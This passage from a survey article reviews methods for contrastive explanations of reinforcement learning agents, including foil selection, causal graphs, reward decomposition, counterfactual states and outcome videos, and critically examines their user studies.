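The long corridor is the fact, so it is excluded as a foil. Of the remaining routes, the foil is the lobby according to the robot's values and the short corridor according to the worker's. The contrast module would then use the robot's values to compare the long corridor with the short one.

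The benefit measured in the exercise study is harder to extend to reinforcement learning agents. Participants learned to make good choices themselves, but explanations of agents are usually meant to help people understand the agent. Someone could get better at picking exercises without being able to predict what the AI will suggest. The simulated AI was also unusually easy to explain, because its score was a sum of a few terms with familiar names. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such terms unless its designers build them in. Each recommendation was also a single step, whereas an agent's choice only makes sense together with the actions that follow it.

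Buçinca and colleagues also used the same human model for every participant. They trained it on the choices of 20 people, who often disagreed with each other, and they suggest that personal models might do better.

The human model predicts what people would choose themselves, which may differ from what they expect an agent to do. For example, a worker in shoes with good grip might always take the short corridor but expect a robot on smooth wheels to avoid it. A model of the worker's own walking habits would then give the wrong foil. This distinction hardly matters for exercises, because the participants and the AI were answering the same question.

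### Predicting what people expect over many steps

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model what a person expects a robot to do over a whole route. They assume that people who watch a robot work out what it values from how it behaves. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for inferring rewards from behaviour.)

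Their example is another delivery robot, which crosses a grid with patches of mud. A person sees it go two steps out of its way to avoid mud and concludes that it gets a penalty for entering mud, but doesn't know how large the penalty is. When the person is shown a new layout where avoiding the mud takes four extra steps, they may expect the robot to go round again, but it goes straight through because its penalty for mud is only three times its penalty for a step.

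The person's foil here is the full detour. Changing one action and then following the robot's policy never produces this route. It produces paths that avoid the mud at one point and cross it later, which no values for mud and steps would justify. Lee and colleagues instead sample values the person might attribute to the robot, given what the person has seen so far, and compute the best route under each. The system treats these routes as the predicted foils and picks the demonstration that should teach the person most, given those foils.

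Lee and colleagues tested this method on 216 people in three grid tasks, and analysed the results of 212. Participants watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's route in new layouts. On hard layouts, they got 44% right when the system had selected demonstrations using predicted expectations, and 37% when it had used one-action changes. On easy layouts, they got 83% right with predicted expectations and 90% with one-action changes. There was no significant effect overall, and the demonstrations based on predicted expectations took more mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few of these demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

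This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the system used the foils to choose demonstrations and didn't explain why the robot had rejected them. But it suggests that an accurate foil can overwhelm a beginner.

One remedy is to keep checking what the person believes. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests between the demonstrations. Their system keeps many weighted guesses about what the learner thinks the robot is rewarded for. When the learner gives a wrong answer, the system raises the weight of the guesses that fit it and uses them to choose the next demonstration. Compared with a baseline, this reduced regret by 43%, where regret is the reward lost by following the participants' predicted routes instead of the robot's. The improvement can't be credited to better foils alone, because the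 method also included tests, feedback and extra demonstrations.

Personal models are not yet standard even in this line of work. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) uses the same kind of belief model to target misconceptions that learners share, and gives everyone the same lessons. Narayan notes that the model could also adapt to each learner.

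Predicting what a user expects can be simpler when an agent has few possible actions. Wang and colleagues propose that a robot should store, for each action, the set of actions that a user expects next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains the action and then adds it to the set, assuming that the user will expect it in future. The robot can store separate sets for each user. The method is designed for deciding when to explain, but the stored actions could also serve as foils.

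Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, predict the foil itself for smart homes and offices. Such a building follows rules written by people, so every possible foil is the action of some rule. Their program ranks the rules by four clues:

- how many conditions the rule shares with the one that fired
- whether the user wrote the rule
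- how often it fires
- how often the system has explained it before

Suppose the air conditioning comes on because the room is above 25°C, someone is in it and it is summer. A rule that turns on a fan when the room is above 25°C and occupied shares two of these three conditions, so its similarity score is 2/3. The program might then explain why the air conditioning came on instead of the fan. Herbold and colleagues tested the program in four scenarios and showed that it works as designed, but they did not measure how often it finds the alternative a real user expected. A trained agent has no list of rules to search, but its past behaviour could give similar clues about what users are used to.

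Chess, which has an enormous record of human decisions, suggests how accurate predictions might become with far more data. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3, a neural network trained on human games, as the most accurate predictor of human moves, and *Amadeus* (2026) gives its accuracy as 57.1%. An explainer that used Maia-3's top prediction as the foil would therefore often be wrong. The figure probably also overstates how well Maia-3 would predict foils, because some of the moves it predicts correctly must be good moves that a chess engine would also choose, and those need no foil.

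Adapting the predictions to one person helps only a little. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version, Maia-2, to individual players using 20 games from each, which raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. An older method needed 5,000 games per player, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, for a similar gain. Like the exercise model, these networks predict what people would do themselves, not what people expect an engine to do.

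None of these studies compares a predicted foil with the second-best action in explanations of a trained agent. The case for predicting foils in reinforcement learning therefore rests on the exercise experiment and on mixed results from teaching with demonstrations.

### When to ask, when to predict and when to use the default

If someone asks about a particular decision and has a moment to spare, the explainer should ask what they expected. The discomfort in the exercise study is not a strong argument against asking, because participants there had to commit to an answer 14 times and the AI argued against their answer whenever they disagreed with it. A worker who stops to ask about the robot already has an alternative in mind, so answering "Which way did you think it would go?" takes little effort. If the worker has already named the short corridor, the explainer doesn't need to ask.

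If the agent has just replaced one that the person used, the old policy is a good first guess for the foil. An official guideline is also a good first guess, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using one as the foil for medical decisions.

Predicting what a person expects the agent to do makes sense when asking them is impractical, for example because the explanation must come before the person decides, or because there are too many decisions to ask about each one. Prediction needs data on what similar people expect, so a system could start by asking people and later use their answers to make predictions. Before relying on these predictions, designers should check that they match people's stated expectations more often than the agent's second-best action does. This check should include only cases where people disagreed with the agent, since a model can look accurate overall just by predicting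 that people will agree.

The second-best action is the fallback foil when there is nobody to ask and no data to learn from. It is also the right foil for a developer who wants to know how close the decision was. In either case, the explanation should name the alternative. A worker who hears "I took the long corridor rather than the lobby because the lobby has a wait" can reply that they were asking about the short corridor. If the explanation were only "I took the long corridor to avoid a wait", the worker could think that the short corridor has a queue.

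## Finding the reasons behind the agent's preference

Suppose the explainer has settled on the short corridor as the foil. The robot's Q-value is higher for the long corridor, −7 against −8, but the worker wants to know where the one-point difference comes from. Researchers have developed three main ways to find out. The explainer can trace the effects of each action through a causal graph to the reward, split the reward into parts and compare the two actions on each part, or search for a change in the situation that would make the agent choose the foil.

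### Following causes to the reward

An action influence model is a graph of how an agent's actions affect its surroundings and, eventually, its reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built one for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and try to destroy their opponent. The agent's four actions are to build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine (a soldier) and attack.

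Each node of the graph stands for a quantity, such as the number of barracks, and each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, arrows for "train a marine" run from supply depots and barracks to soldiers, because both buildings affect how many soldiers that action produces. The chain continues from soldiers to destroyed enemy units and buildings, which earn the reward.

The researchers supplied the arrows by hand, and the program learned the size of each effect. It stored the agent's steps during training and used them to fit an equation for each quantity and each action that affects it, such as:

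soldiers after "train a marine" = F(supply depots, barracks)

In the simplest version, F is a weighted sum. The explainer needs these equations because the foil never happened, and the policy doesn't record what the foil would have led to.

To answer "Why not B?" when the agent did A, the program takes four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from A to the reward.
2. It shortens this chain to the quantity that A changes directly, the quantities just before the reward, and the reward itself.
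3. It builds a similar chain for B, using the equations to simulate a situation in which B would have been the best action.
4. It keeps only the quantities whose values differ between the two chains, and adds the reward that A leads to.

Madumal and colleagues call the result a minimally complete contrastive explanation. In their example, a player asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The agent has 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. The simulated situation that favours barracks differs only in having 3 supply depots. A template turns this difference into a sentence saying roughly that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

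This sentence omits the most useful part of the result, which is that the agent would build barracks if it already had three depots. The goal doesn't distinguish the two actions either, since barracks also lead to more soldiers and more destruction. A player who knew the aim of the game would learn only that the agent prefers to have more depots.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, whom they recruited online and divided into four equal groups. Two groups received causal explanations, one in the basic form and the other with extra detail about the actions. A third group received a simpler explanation, which named a quantity the action was likely to increase. The control group only watched the game.

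After five clips of the agent playing, participants watched eight new ones and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantity only | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the control group did barely better. The basic causal explanations raised the average by 2.4 points over no explanation (p = 0.006) and by 2.0 points over the relevant quantity (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its comparison table lists them correctly. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

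Participants rated the basic causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than explanations that only named a relevant quantity. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player.

The study is good evidence for causal explanations but weak evidence for contrastive ones. Participants in the causal groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions and also saw the relevant part of the graph. No group received the same causal chains without the contrast, so the improvement could come from the chains, the contrast or both.

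The method is also limited because someone who knows the task has to supply the graph, and because the program works without any information about what the receiver already believes. It shortens the causal chain by the same rule for everyone, so a veteran player and a beginner who ask the same question get the same answer.

### Good reasons that the agent may not have used

The equations in an action influence model describe the game, and the agent doesn't use them to choose actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the StarCraft II work, acknowledges that the models therefore show what makes an action sensible, but not what led the agent to choose it. If the agent has learned something false, a causal chain could make a bad decision seem reasonable.

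The follow-up makes the explanation match the policy more closely by training a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree has only as many leaves as the agent has actions, which keeps it readable. In StarCraft II, it predicted the agent's next action with 97% accuracy, compared with at most 95% for the action influence model. For a simulated walking robot, the figures were only 68% and 57%.

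The researchers also asked 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. In their 240 explanations, people often mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, for example that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The new method therefore also predicts this later action, so it can explain that the agent trains a marine to make an attack possible.

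In a test with 90 people and three scenarios, the original causal explanations significantly improved predictions in only one scenario, where the agent fights an enemy. Participants got 53% right with these explanations and 38% without any (p = 0.019), but the difference fell just short of significance in a second statistical test (p = 0.056). The new explanations led to better predictions than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were clearly better than the original ones only when the participant had to work with the agent (81% versus 50%). This suggests that a teammate benefits from knowing what the agent is preparing to do.

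### Learning the graph from data

Six years after the StarCraft II study, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) largely removed the need to draw the graph by hand by learning it from data. Yu and others had already done this, but with slower statistical tests. The CausalXRL program records quantities such as the number of barracks on each side while trained agents play MicroRTS, a small strategy game. For every pair of quantities, it estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other, holding the remaining quantities fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are in the same direction.

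Experts still have to choose the quantities, and the method assumes that their list includes everything relevant. If the list leaves out a common cause of two quantities, the program may draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs with eight experienced players of strategy games. Each answered one question with a causal graph of the current position and another with saliency-style scores for each feature. All eight answered correctly with the graph, compared with four with the scores. The paper describes this evidence as exploratory. The questions may also have favoured the graph. One of the two printed examples is about which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and an arrow in the graph can show this directly.

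Even these experts could misread the arrows. One player needed the experimenter's help to understand a graph with negative arrows in both directions between the agent's heavy and ranged units. The arrows represented a trade-off between building the two types of unit. Both arrows disappeared from a graph of the agent's overall strategy when the researchers raised the threshold for drawing arrows from a 95% to a 99% interval.

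CausalXRL still has the other limits of the StarCraft II work. It shows every user the same graph, and its study doesn't isolate the effect of a contrast. In one respect it is less contrastive than the older method, because its arrows are no longer labelled with actions. A player can ask what more barracks would lead to, but the graph doesn't directly compare the agent's action with a foil.

Causal chains best suit people who are learning the task or working alongside the agent and want to know what an action is for. They are less suitable for a developer looking for faults, who needs the agent's own reasons, including the bad ones.

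### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition gets closer to those reasons. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into types that a person can recognise. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

An explainer can then subtract the foil's value from the fact's for each type of reward. The delivery robot has two types on these routes, one for time and one for slipping.

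| Type of reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −7 | −4 | −3 |
| Slipping | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | −7 | −8 | +1 |

The long corridor scores 3 points lower on time and 4 points higher on slipping, which accounts for all of its one-point lead. The agent chooses by adding up these scores, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision.

Real agents can have many types of reward, and a complete list of differences could overwhelm people. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. To find it, the program sorts the advantages from largest to smallest and adds them up until the sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. In the delivery example, the advantage in slipping alone is enough to explain the choice, because it is 4 and the disadvantages total 3.

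Shortening the explanation matters more when there are other advantages. Suppose the long corridor also gained 1 point for less wear on the wheels and 0.5 for disturbing fewer people. Avoiding slips would still be enough to outweigh the lost time, so the explanation would leave out wheel wear and disturbance. But if the robot slipped on only 12.5% of trips, avoiding slips would be worth 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 points lost on time. The explanation would then have to include wheel wear too, since 2.5 + 1 is greater than 3.

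"Sufficient" describes the agent's arithmetic, not what the receiver needs to know. If the worker doubts that the robot has noticed which corridor is shorter, an explanation that mentions only slipping doesn't address that doubt.

The separate values can still help workers A and B, who both expected the robot to lose only 1 point per trip to slipping on average. If they saw a figure of 4, they would learn that they had underestimated the loss, but not whether they were wrong about how often the robot slips or how many points it loses each time.

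### What non-experts made of the reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no background in AI, including university students. Participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four targets to attack. They predicted each of its 14 choices before seeing it, and at the end described how the agent made decisions.

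One group saw reward bars, a chart with one bar for each type of reward and each possible action. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

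No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and on three of them the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time more often than all the others combined (17 times against 10). Some tried to consider everything they had seen. By contrast, a participant in the control group predicted one of these decisions correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

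Reward bars also revealed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for actions that attacked enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random to explore the game, and some of those actions hit its own side. The random actions stopped after training, but the agent's values still included the penalties. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars.

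A developer would be glad to find this fault, but a casual user could conclude from the bars that attacking enemies usually harms friends. Reward bars show what the agent expects, which can differ from what will happen. Amitai and colleagues have since combined reward bars with videos of the outcomes.

### When the reward has no useful parts

Some agents receive only one kind of reward, such as a point for winning. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes a way to train such agents to also predict things that a person would understand, such as how much damage each base will take. A second part of the network combines these predictions into the Q-value. Because the agent chooses actions based on these predictions, the differences between the predictions for two actions are part of its actual reasoning.

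If the delivery robot worked this way, it could predict how many steps and slips each route would involve. It would then multiply the number of steps by a weight of −1 and the number of slips by a weight of −20.

| Prediction | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7 | 4 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Slips | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −20 | +4 |

The contributions are the same as before, but the table now shows how often the robot slips separately from the penalty for slipping, whereas reward decomposition combines the two into a single figure. Worker A can see that the robot slips on one trip in five, and worker B can see that the penalty is 20.

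In a neural network, the weight of one prediction usually depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed number to put in the table. Lin and colleagues therefore move gradually from the foil's predictions to the chosen action's. At each point they measure how strongly the Q-value responds to each prediction, and the average response becomes that prediction's weight. With this technique, called integrated gradients, the contributions still add up to the difference between the two Q-values. The program can then select a minimal sufficient explanation in the usual way.

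These explanations revealed two mistakes. One agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without running off the track. Near the right edge, it sensibly pushed the cart left, and the explanation gave the edge as the reason. In the mirror-image position near the left edge, it pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation gave the angle of the pole as the reason. The agent had given too little weight to the left edge, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

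The other agent played a StarCraft II game with two lanes and lost after it failed to defend the bottom one, even though it had enough resources to do so. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a stronger defence would work, but gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that its training opponent had probably never beaten it with this kind of attack, and they suggest training against more varied opponents.

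These examples make a good case for using the method to debug agents. They don't show that other people would spot the same faults, since the researchers interpreted the charts themselves and ran no user study. The method also requires designers to choose the predictions and build them into the agent before training. This did not make the agents play worse than standard ones in the three test games.

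### Explaining a trade-off between whole plans

A minimal sufficient explanation mentions only what counts in favour of the agent's choice. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, also present what counts against it. They describe a robot that plans a route through a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. For each aim, their program looks for another route that does better than the robot's. It considers only routes that no other route beats on every aim, and it can require a minimum improvement so that the alternative isn't nearly identical to the robot's plan.

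The explanation then follows a template that covers what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and why it was rejected, which is that the improvement does not make up for the harm. For the delivery robot, the explanation could be: "I could save three steps by taking the short corridor, but I would slip on one trip in five, and the time saved is not worth that." The worker learns that the robot took the extra steps into account and can decide whether they agree with its priorities.

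The user study tested this kind of judgement by giving participants a list of costs, such as $1 for each second of travel, and asking whether the robot's route was the best one for someone with those costs. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with different priorities. Each of the 99 participants gave three answers. The 50 who saw explanations had about 3.8 times the odds of judging correctly, compared with the 49 who saw only the robot's route and its expected results. They were also 0.42 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 4.

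Some of this improvement probably came from seeing the alternatives. The explanations showed participants up to three other routes, whose costs they could add up with a calculator, while the control group had to find other routes on the map. Finding good alternatives is a large part of the work when a building has many possible routes. No group saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons for rejecting them, so the experiment did not test the effect of the alternatives separately.

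This approach suits people who have to approve a plan and know their own priorities. But it provides one foil for each aim rather than asking which route the person expected, so a worker with an unusual route in mind may not find it among the alternatives. It also needs a model of the building to calculate other routes, and many reinforcement learning agents have no such model.

### Changing the situation until the agent chooses the foil

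The remaining approach describes a situation in which the agent would act differently, without stating the agent's reasons. For example, the delivery robot would take the short corridor if it slipped on fewer than 15% of trips, or if the penalty for a slip were less than 15 points. A search program has to determine which change is smaller, and there is no obvious way to compare a percentage with a penalty.

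The search must also find a change that makes the robot choose the foil, not just any other route. If the long corridor were one step longer, the robot would go through the lobby instead, which would then have the highest value at −7.5. This small change alters the decision, but it doesn't help a worker who asked about the short corridor.

A trained agent's policy responds only to what the agent can observe. If a robot's sensors don't measure how slippery the floor is, a manager who buys a better floor covering will see no change in the robot's route until it learns new values. Programs that search for changed situations usually avoid this problem by altering only the state the agent observes, such as the image on a game screen.

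Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used a neural network to create counterfactual images for the arcade game Space Invaders. They warn that an agent's response is a poor test of whether an image makes sense, because an agent may also react to unrealistic images or to changes too small for people to see. Non-experts rated the realism of the created images at 4.00 on a six-point scale and real ones at 4.97.

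*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) sorts stored game states by the action the agent chose in each. One network learns to turn a state from one group into a state from another, while a second learns to distinguish the results from real states. The user study compared this method with the earlier one on Pac-Man agents with different strategies, including one that avoided ghosts and one that sought power pills. The new method worked best for identifying the agents' strategies.

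A created state may look convincing even if the agent could never reach it. Gajcin and Dusparic's *RACCER* (2023) therefore searches among states that the agent can reach from its current position. It prefers states that are only a few actions away, that the agent is likely to reach under its own policy, and that don't depend on luck. In a user study, people who saw these states predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who saw states from *GANterfactual-RL*, who were right 71% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helps.

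Later versions of the program look either for future actions that would lead to a state where the agent decides differently, or for past actions that would have done so. A manager who wants to influence the robot needs the first kind, while someone investigating an accident needs the second.

In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) also tested semi-factual ("even if") explanations. Users rated them highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on how well users understood the agent, so high ratings are weak evidence that this kind of explanation improves understanding.

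The most realistic test so far uses a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares the methods on 100 of the agent's decisions. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

| | *GANterfactual-RL* | Original *RACCER* |
|---|---|---|
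| States that are physically possible | 82% | 100% |
| Features changed, on average | 69% | 31% |
| Time to produce one explanation | Under a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training | 191 seconds |

Some of the impossible states had more bikes at a station than it could hold. Even the better method changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, so the person still has to work out which ones matter. A dispatcher could easily think the weather explained the agent's preference when the real reason was the number of bikes.

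The test also accepted any change in the agent's action. A state where the agent moved nine bikes instead of ten would have qualified, even if the dispatcher wanted to know why the bikes didn't go to another station. Explanations of this kind are most useful to people who can change the situation, or to testers who want to find where an agent's behaviour switches. The bike-sharing study included no users, so it doesn't show whether a dispatcher could do either with a list of 12 changes.

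## Showing what the alternative would have led to

The Atari and bike-sharing studies create counterfactual states by changing the situation until the agent acts differently. An explainer can also keep the situation as it is, make the agent take the foil, and show what happens. In the delivery building, a simulator would send a copy of the robot down the short corridor, and the worker could compare that trip with the real one. This requires a simulator or a model that has learned to predict how each action changes the state, but the agent's reward doesn't need separate parts.

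### Building a policy that follows the user's suggestion

Van der Waa and colleagues' method lets the user ask about a whole course of action. In their grid, the agent has to get from the bottom-left corner to the top right. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. Changing a single action would not produce this foil, so the program builds a second policy that follows the user's suggestion.

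To show what the alternative would have led to, the program must first translate what happens in the grid into words. The researchers propose a set of classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question about a state, such as whether the agent is next to a wall. A second translation predicts an action's outcome, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. Designers choose these concepts and mark each outcome as good or bad. The classifiers can learn while the agent explores during training, but they don't affect its behaviour because it never uses them.

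The program then adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the values the agent learned, Q_I is the bonus for the actions the user asked about, and Q_f determines the foil policy. The delivery robot's values are −7 for the long corridor and −8 for the short one, so the bonus for the short corridor has to be greater than 1. A bonus of 1.1 would raise the short corridor's value to −6.9, so the robot would take it.

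To learn Q_I, the program simulates the next n steps and gives a reward for each action that the user suggested:

R_I = (λ_f / λ) × w × [R(s, foil action) − R(s, learned action)] × (1 + ε)

The square brackets contain the difference in reward between the two actions, and ε is a small margin that breaks the tie in the foil's favour. The result is negative whenever the foil's reward is lower than the learned action's, which would discourage the action the user asked about, so the subtraction should be reversed. The formula also compares only immediate rewards. The delivery robot's first step carries a penalty of 1 on either route, so the bonus at the junction would be zero. Comparing Q-values would avoid this.

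The other terms control how closely the agent follows the suggestion, and for how long. The agent's own discount factor is λ, and λ_f is a separate one for the bonus. If λ_f is 0, the agent takes the suggested action whenever it is near the place the user asked about. If λ_f is close to 1, the agent may take a different action first when this gives it more chances to follow the suggestion later. The weight w depends on the distance d between the simulated state and the state where the user asked the question:

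w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

The weight falls from 1 at the starting state to 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and almost zero at 3σ, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A designer who wants the foil to cover the whole short corridor has to set σ high enough. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps.

A bonus for following the user's suggestion still lets the agent depart from it when another action earns enough extra reward, for example to get round a trap. The simulation then shows what this agent would do if it favoured the user's idea, which is a fairer comparison than a route that ignores obvious dangers. Forcing the agent to do exactly what the user described would be simpler, and with a bonus the agent may depart so far from the suggestion that the answer is about a route the user didn't have in mind.

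### Reporting only the differences

The program simulates the agent's policy and the foil's policy from the same state, translates each run into a list of concepts and outcomes, and compares the two lists. It can then report either the items that appear only on the agent's list or all items that appear on just one of the two lists.

The first option fails for the delivery robot because it would leave out slipping, a consequence of the short corridor that appears only on the foil's list. The second option would include it. Neither option handles the difference in route length well, because the lists record whether something happens, not how often. Both trips consist of steps, so both lists would include "takes a step" and the explanation would omit it. The worker would not learn that one route takes four steps and the other seven. To show this difference, a designer would have to define "takes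 more than five steps" as a separate outcome.

In a pilot survey, Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent. They also indicated which properties had affected their choices, such as length, amount of information, and whether the explanation covered a single action or the agent's strategy. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the strategy and gave plenty of information.

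The pilot measured which explanations participants preferred but didn't test their understanding by having them predict the agent's next action, so they may have preferred explanations that taught them little. The researchers note that the best next action in this grid was usually obvious, which could make an explanation of a single action seem trivial. Some examples were contrastive and others listed all the consequences, but the reported results don't compare the two types. Participants' preference for plenty of information is, if anything, evidence against the idea that people want only the differences.

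### How one simulated run can hide the reason

An action can have several possible results, so two simulations of the same policy may differ. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest reporting the most probable run, which they build by choosing the most likely next state at each step.

Showing only the most probable run would hide the reason for the delivery robot's choice. Four in five trips through the short corridor involve no slip, so the most probable run takes four steps and ends safely, for a return of −4, compared with −7 for the long corridor. A worker who saw these two runs would conclude that the short corridor is better and that the robot chose the wrong route.

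Choosing the most likely state at every step makes this worse for risks that build up over time. A robot with a 40% chance of slipping on each of four steps would slip at least once on 87% of its trips, but the simulated run would never include a slip, because at each step the robot is more likely not to slip.

Simulating many runs solves most of the problem. In 100 trips through the short corridor, the robot slips about 20 times, usually between 16 and 24. The explanation "In 100 simulated trips, I slipped 20 times" would correct worker A, who underestimated how often the robot slips. Worker B underestimated how much a slip lowers the return, so the explanation should also report the average return.

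Even 100 runs can be too few for comparing averages. The short corridor has a better average than the long one if the robot slips fewer than 15 times, which happens in about 8% of sets of 100 runs. With 1,000 runs, the short corridor would almost never have the better average. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that, instead of a single run, a program could build a Markov chain, which is a map of the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. This would keep the risk of slipping in the explanation, but the program would still have to turn the map into something a worker can read.

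### Outcome videos on a simulated motorway

COViz, a method by Amitai and colleagues, shows people the outcomes of the agent's preferred action and its second-best action instead of describing them. At each moment, the program saves the state of the simulation and makes the agent take its second-best action, then follow its own policy for about seven steps. The program then returns to the saved state, has the agent take its preferred action, and shows both futures in the same video. In the driving simulation, a red rectangle marks the alternative car as its path separates from that of the real one.

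An agent makes far too many decisions for a person to watch all of them. COViz ranks them by how different the two futures are at the end:

importance = |V(last state after the fact) − V(last state after the foil)|

V is the total reward the agent expects from a state onwards. In the studies, participants watched four of the highest-ranked decisions for each agent.

The agents drove on a simulated multi-lane motorway and received rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and using the right-hand lane. The size of each reward differed between the three agents. For example, the first received 8 for using the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants had to work out which of two rewards was larger for each agent, and their score was the proportion they got right.

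In the first study, each of the 115 people left after exclusions saw one kind of explanation. A control group watched videos of what the agent did, without any alternative. In the second study, each of 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, with a different agent for each. The reward bars came from reward decomposition.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | not tested |
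| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos of both outcomes and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining outcome videos with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while the videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. The combination may have been better because the bars show what reward the agent expects, and the videos show what happens on the road.

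The studies can't confirm this explanation, because the combined condition also included reward bars for the alternative action. People who saw only reward bars got them just for the agent's chosen action. No group saw both sets of bars without a video, so some or all of the improvement could have come from comparing the bars. In the second study, participants also always saw the combination last, after practising with the other two explanations. The first study didn't have this ordering problem, and the improvement there was about as large.

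Participants did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants (57%) ranked the outcome videos first and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, the control group gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences between groups were not significant. A designer who asked only about preferences, as in the pilot with the grid, would probably have rejected the most effective explanation.

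### Were the scores better than guessing?

Amitai and colleagues conclude that outcome videos and reward bars each led to better-than-random performance. Whether this is true depends on how many answers participants could choose from. The four scores for a single explanation were 0.42, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.48, which are all below chance if there were two answers (0.5) but above it if there were three (0.33).

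The sample question in the paper names two rewards, but earlier studies by members of the same group also let participants answer that the agent was indifferent between the two. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) offered this third answer in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using three agents with the same reward values. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) did the same in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, which introduced Contrastive Highlights, the forerunner of COViz. If the later studies kept this format, the chance level is one third, which is consistent with the control group's score of 0.31.

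However, none of the three agents in the COViz studies was indifferent between any two rewards. Someone who ruled out indifference and tossed a coin between the other two answers would have scored 0.5, more than people scored with outcome videos or reward bars alone. The claim therefore holds only in comparison with guessing evenly among all three answers, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Only people who had both the videos and the bars scored clearly above both kinds of guessing.

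The control group is a more useful comparison than random guessing, because people who watch an agent don't guess at random. In the 2022 study, participants who saw only ordinary videos of an agent that cared most about speed got 18% or 26% of the answers right, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes. Both figures are below the one third expected from random guessing, which suggests that the videos misled them. In the first COViz study, participants who saw outcome videos scored 0.11 higher than those in the control condition, but the paper doesn't report whether this difference is significant.

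The Contrastive Highlights paper also found that the combination worked best, in studies of 90 and 50 people. These studies closely match the COViz studies in size and design and may be the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as a separate replication.

### Why one changed action often makes little difference

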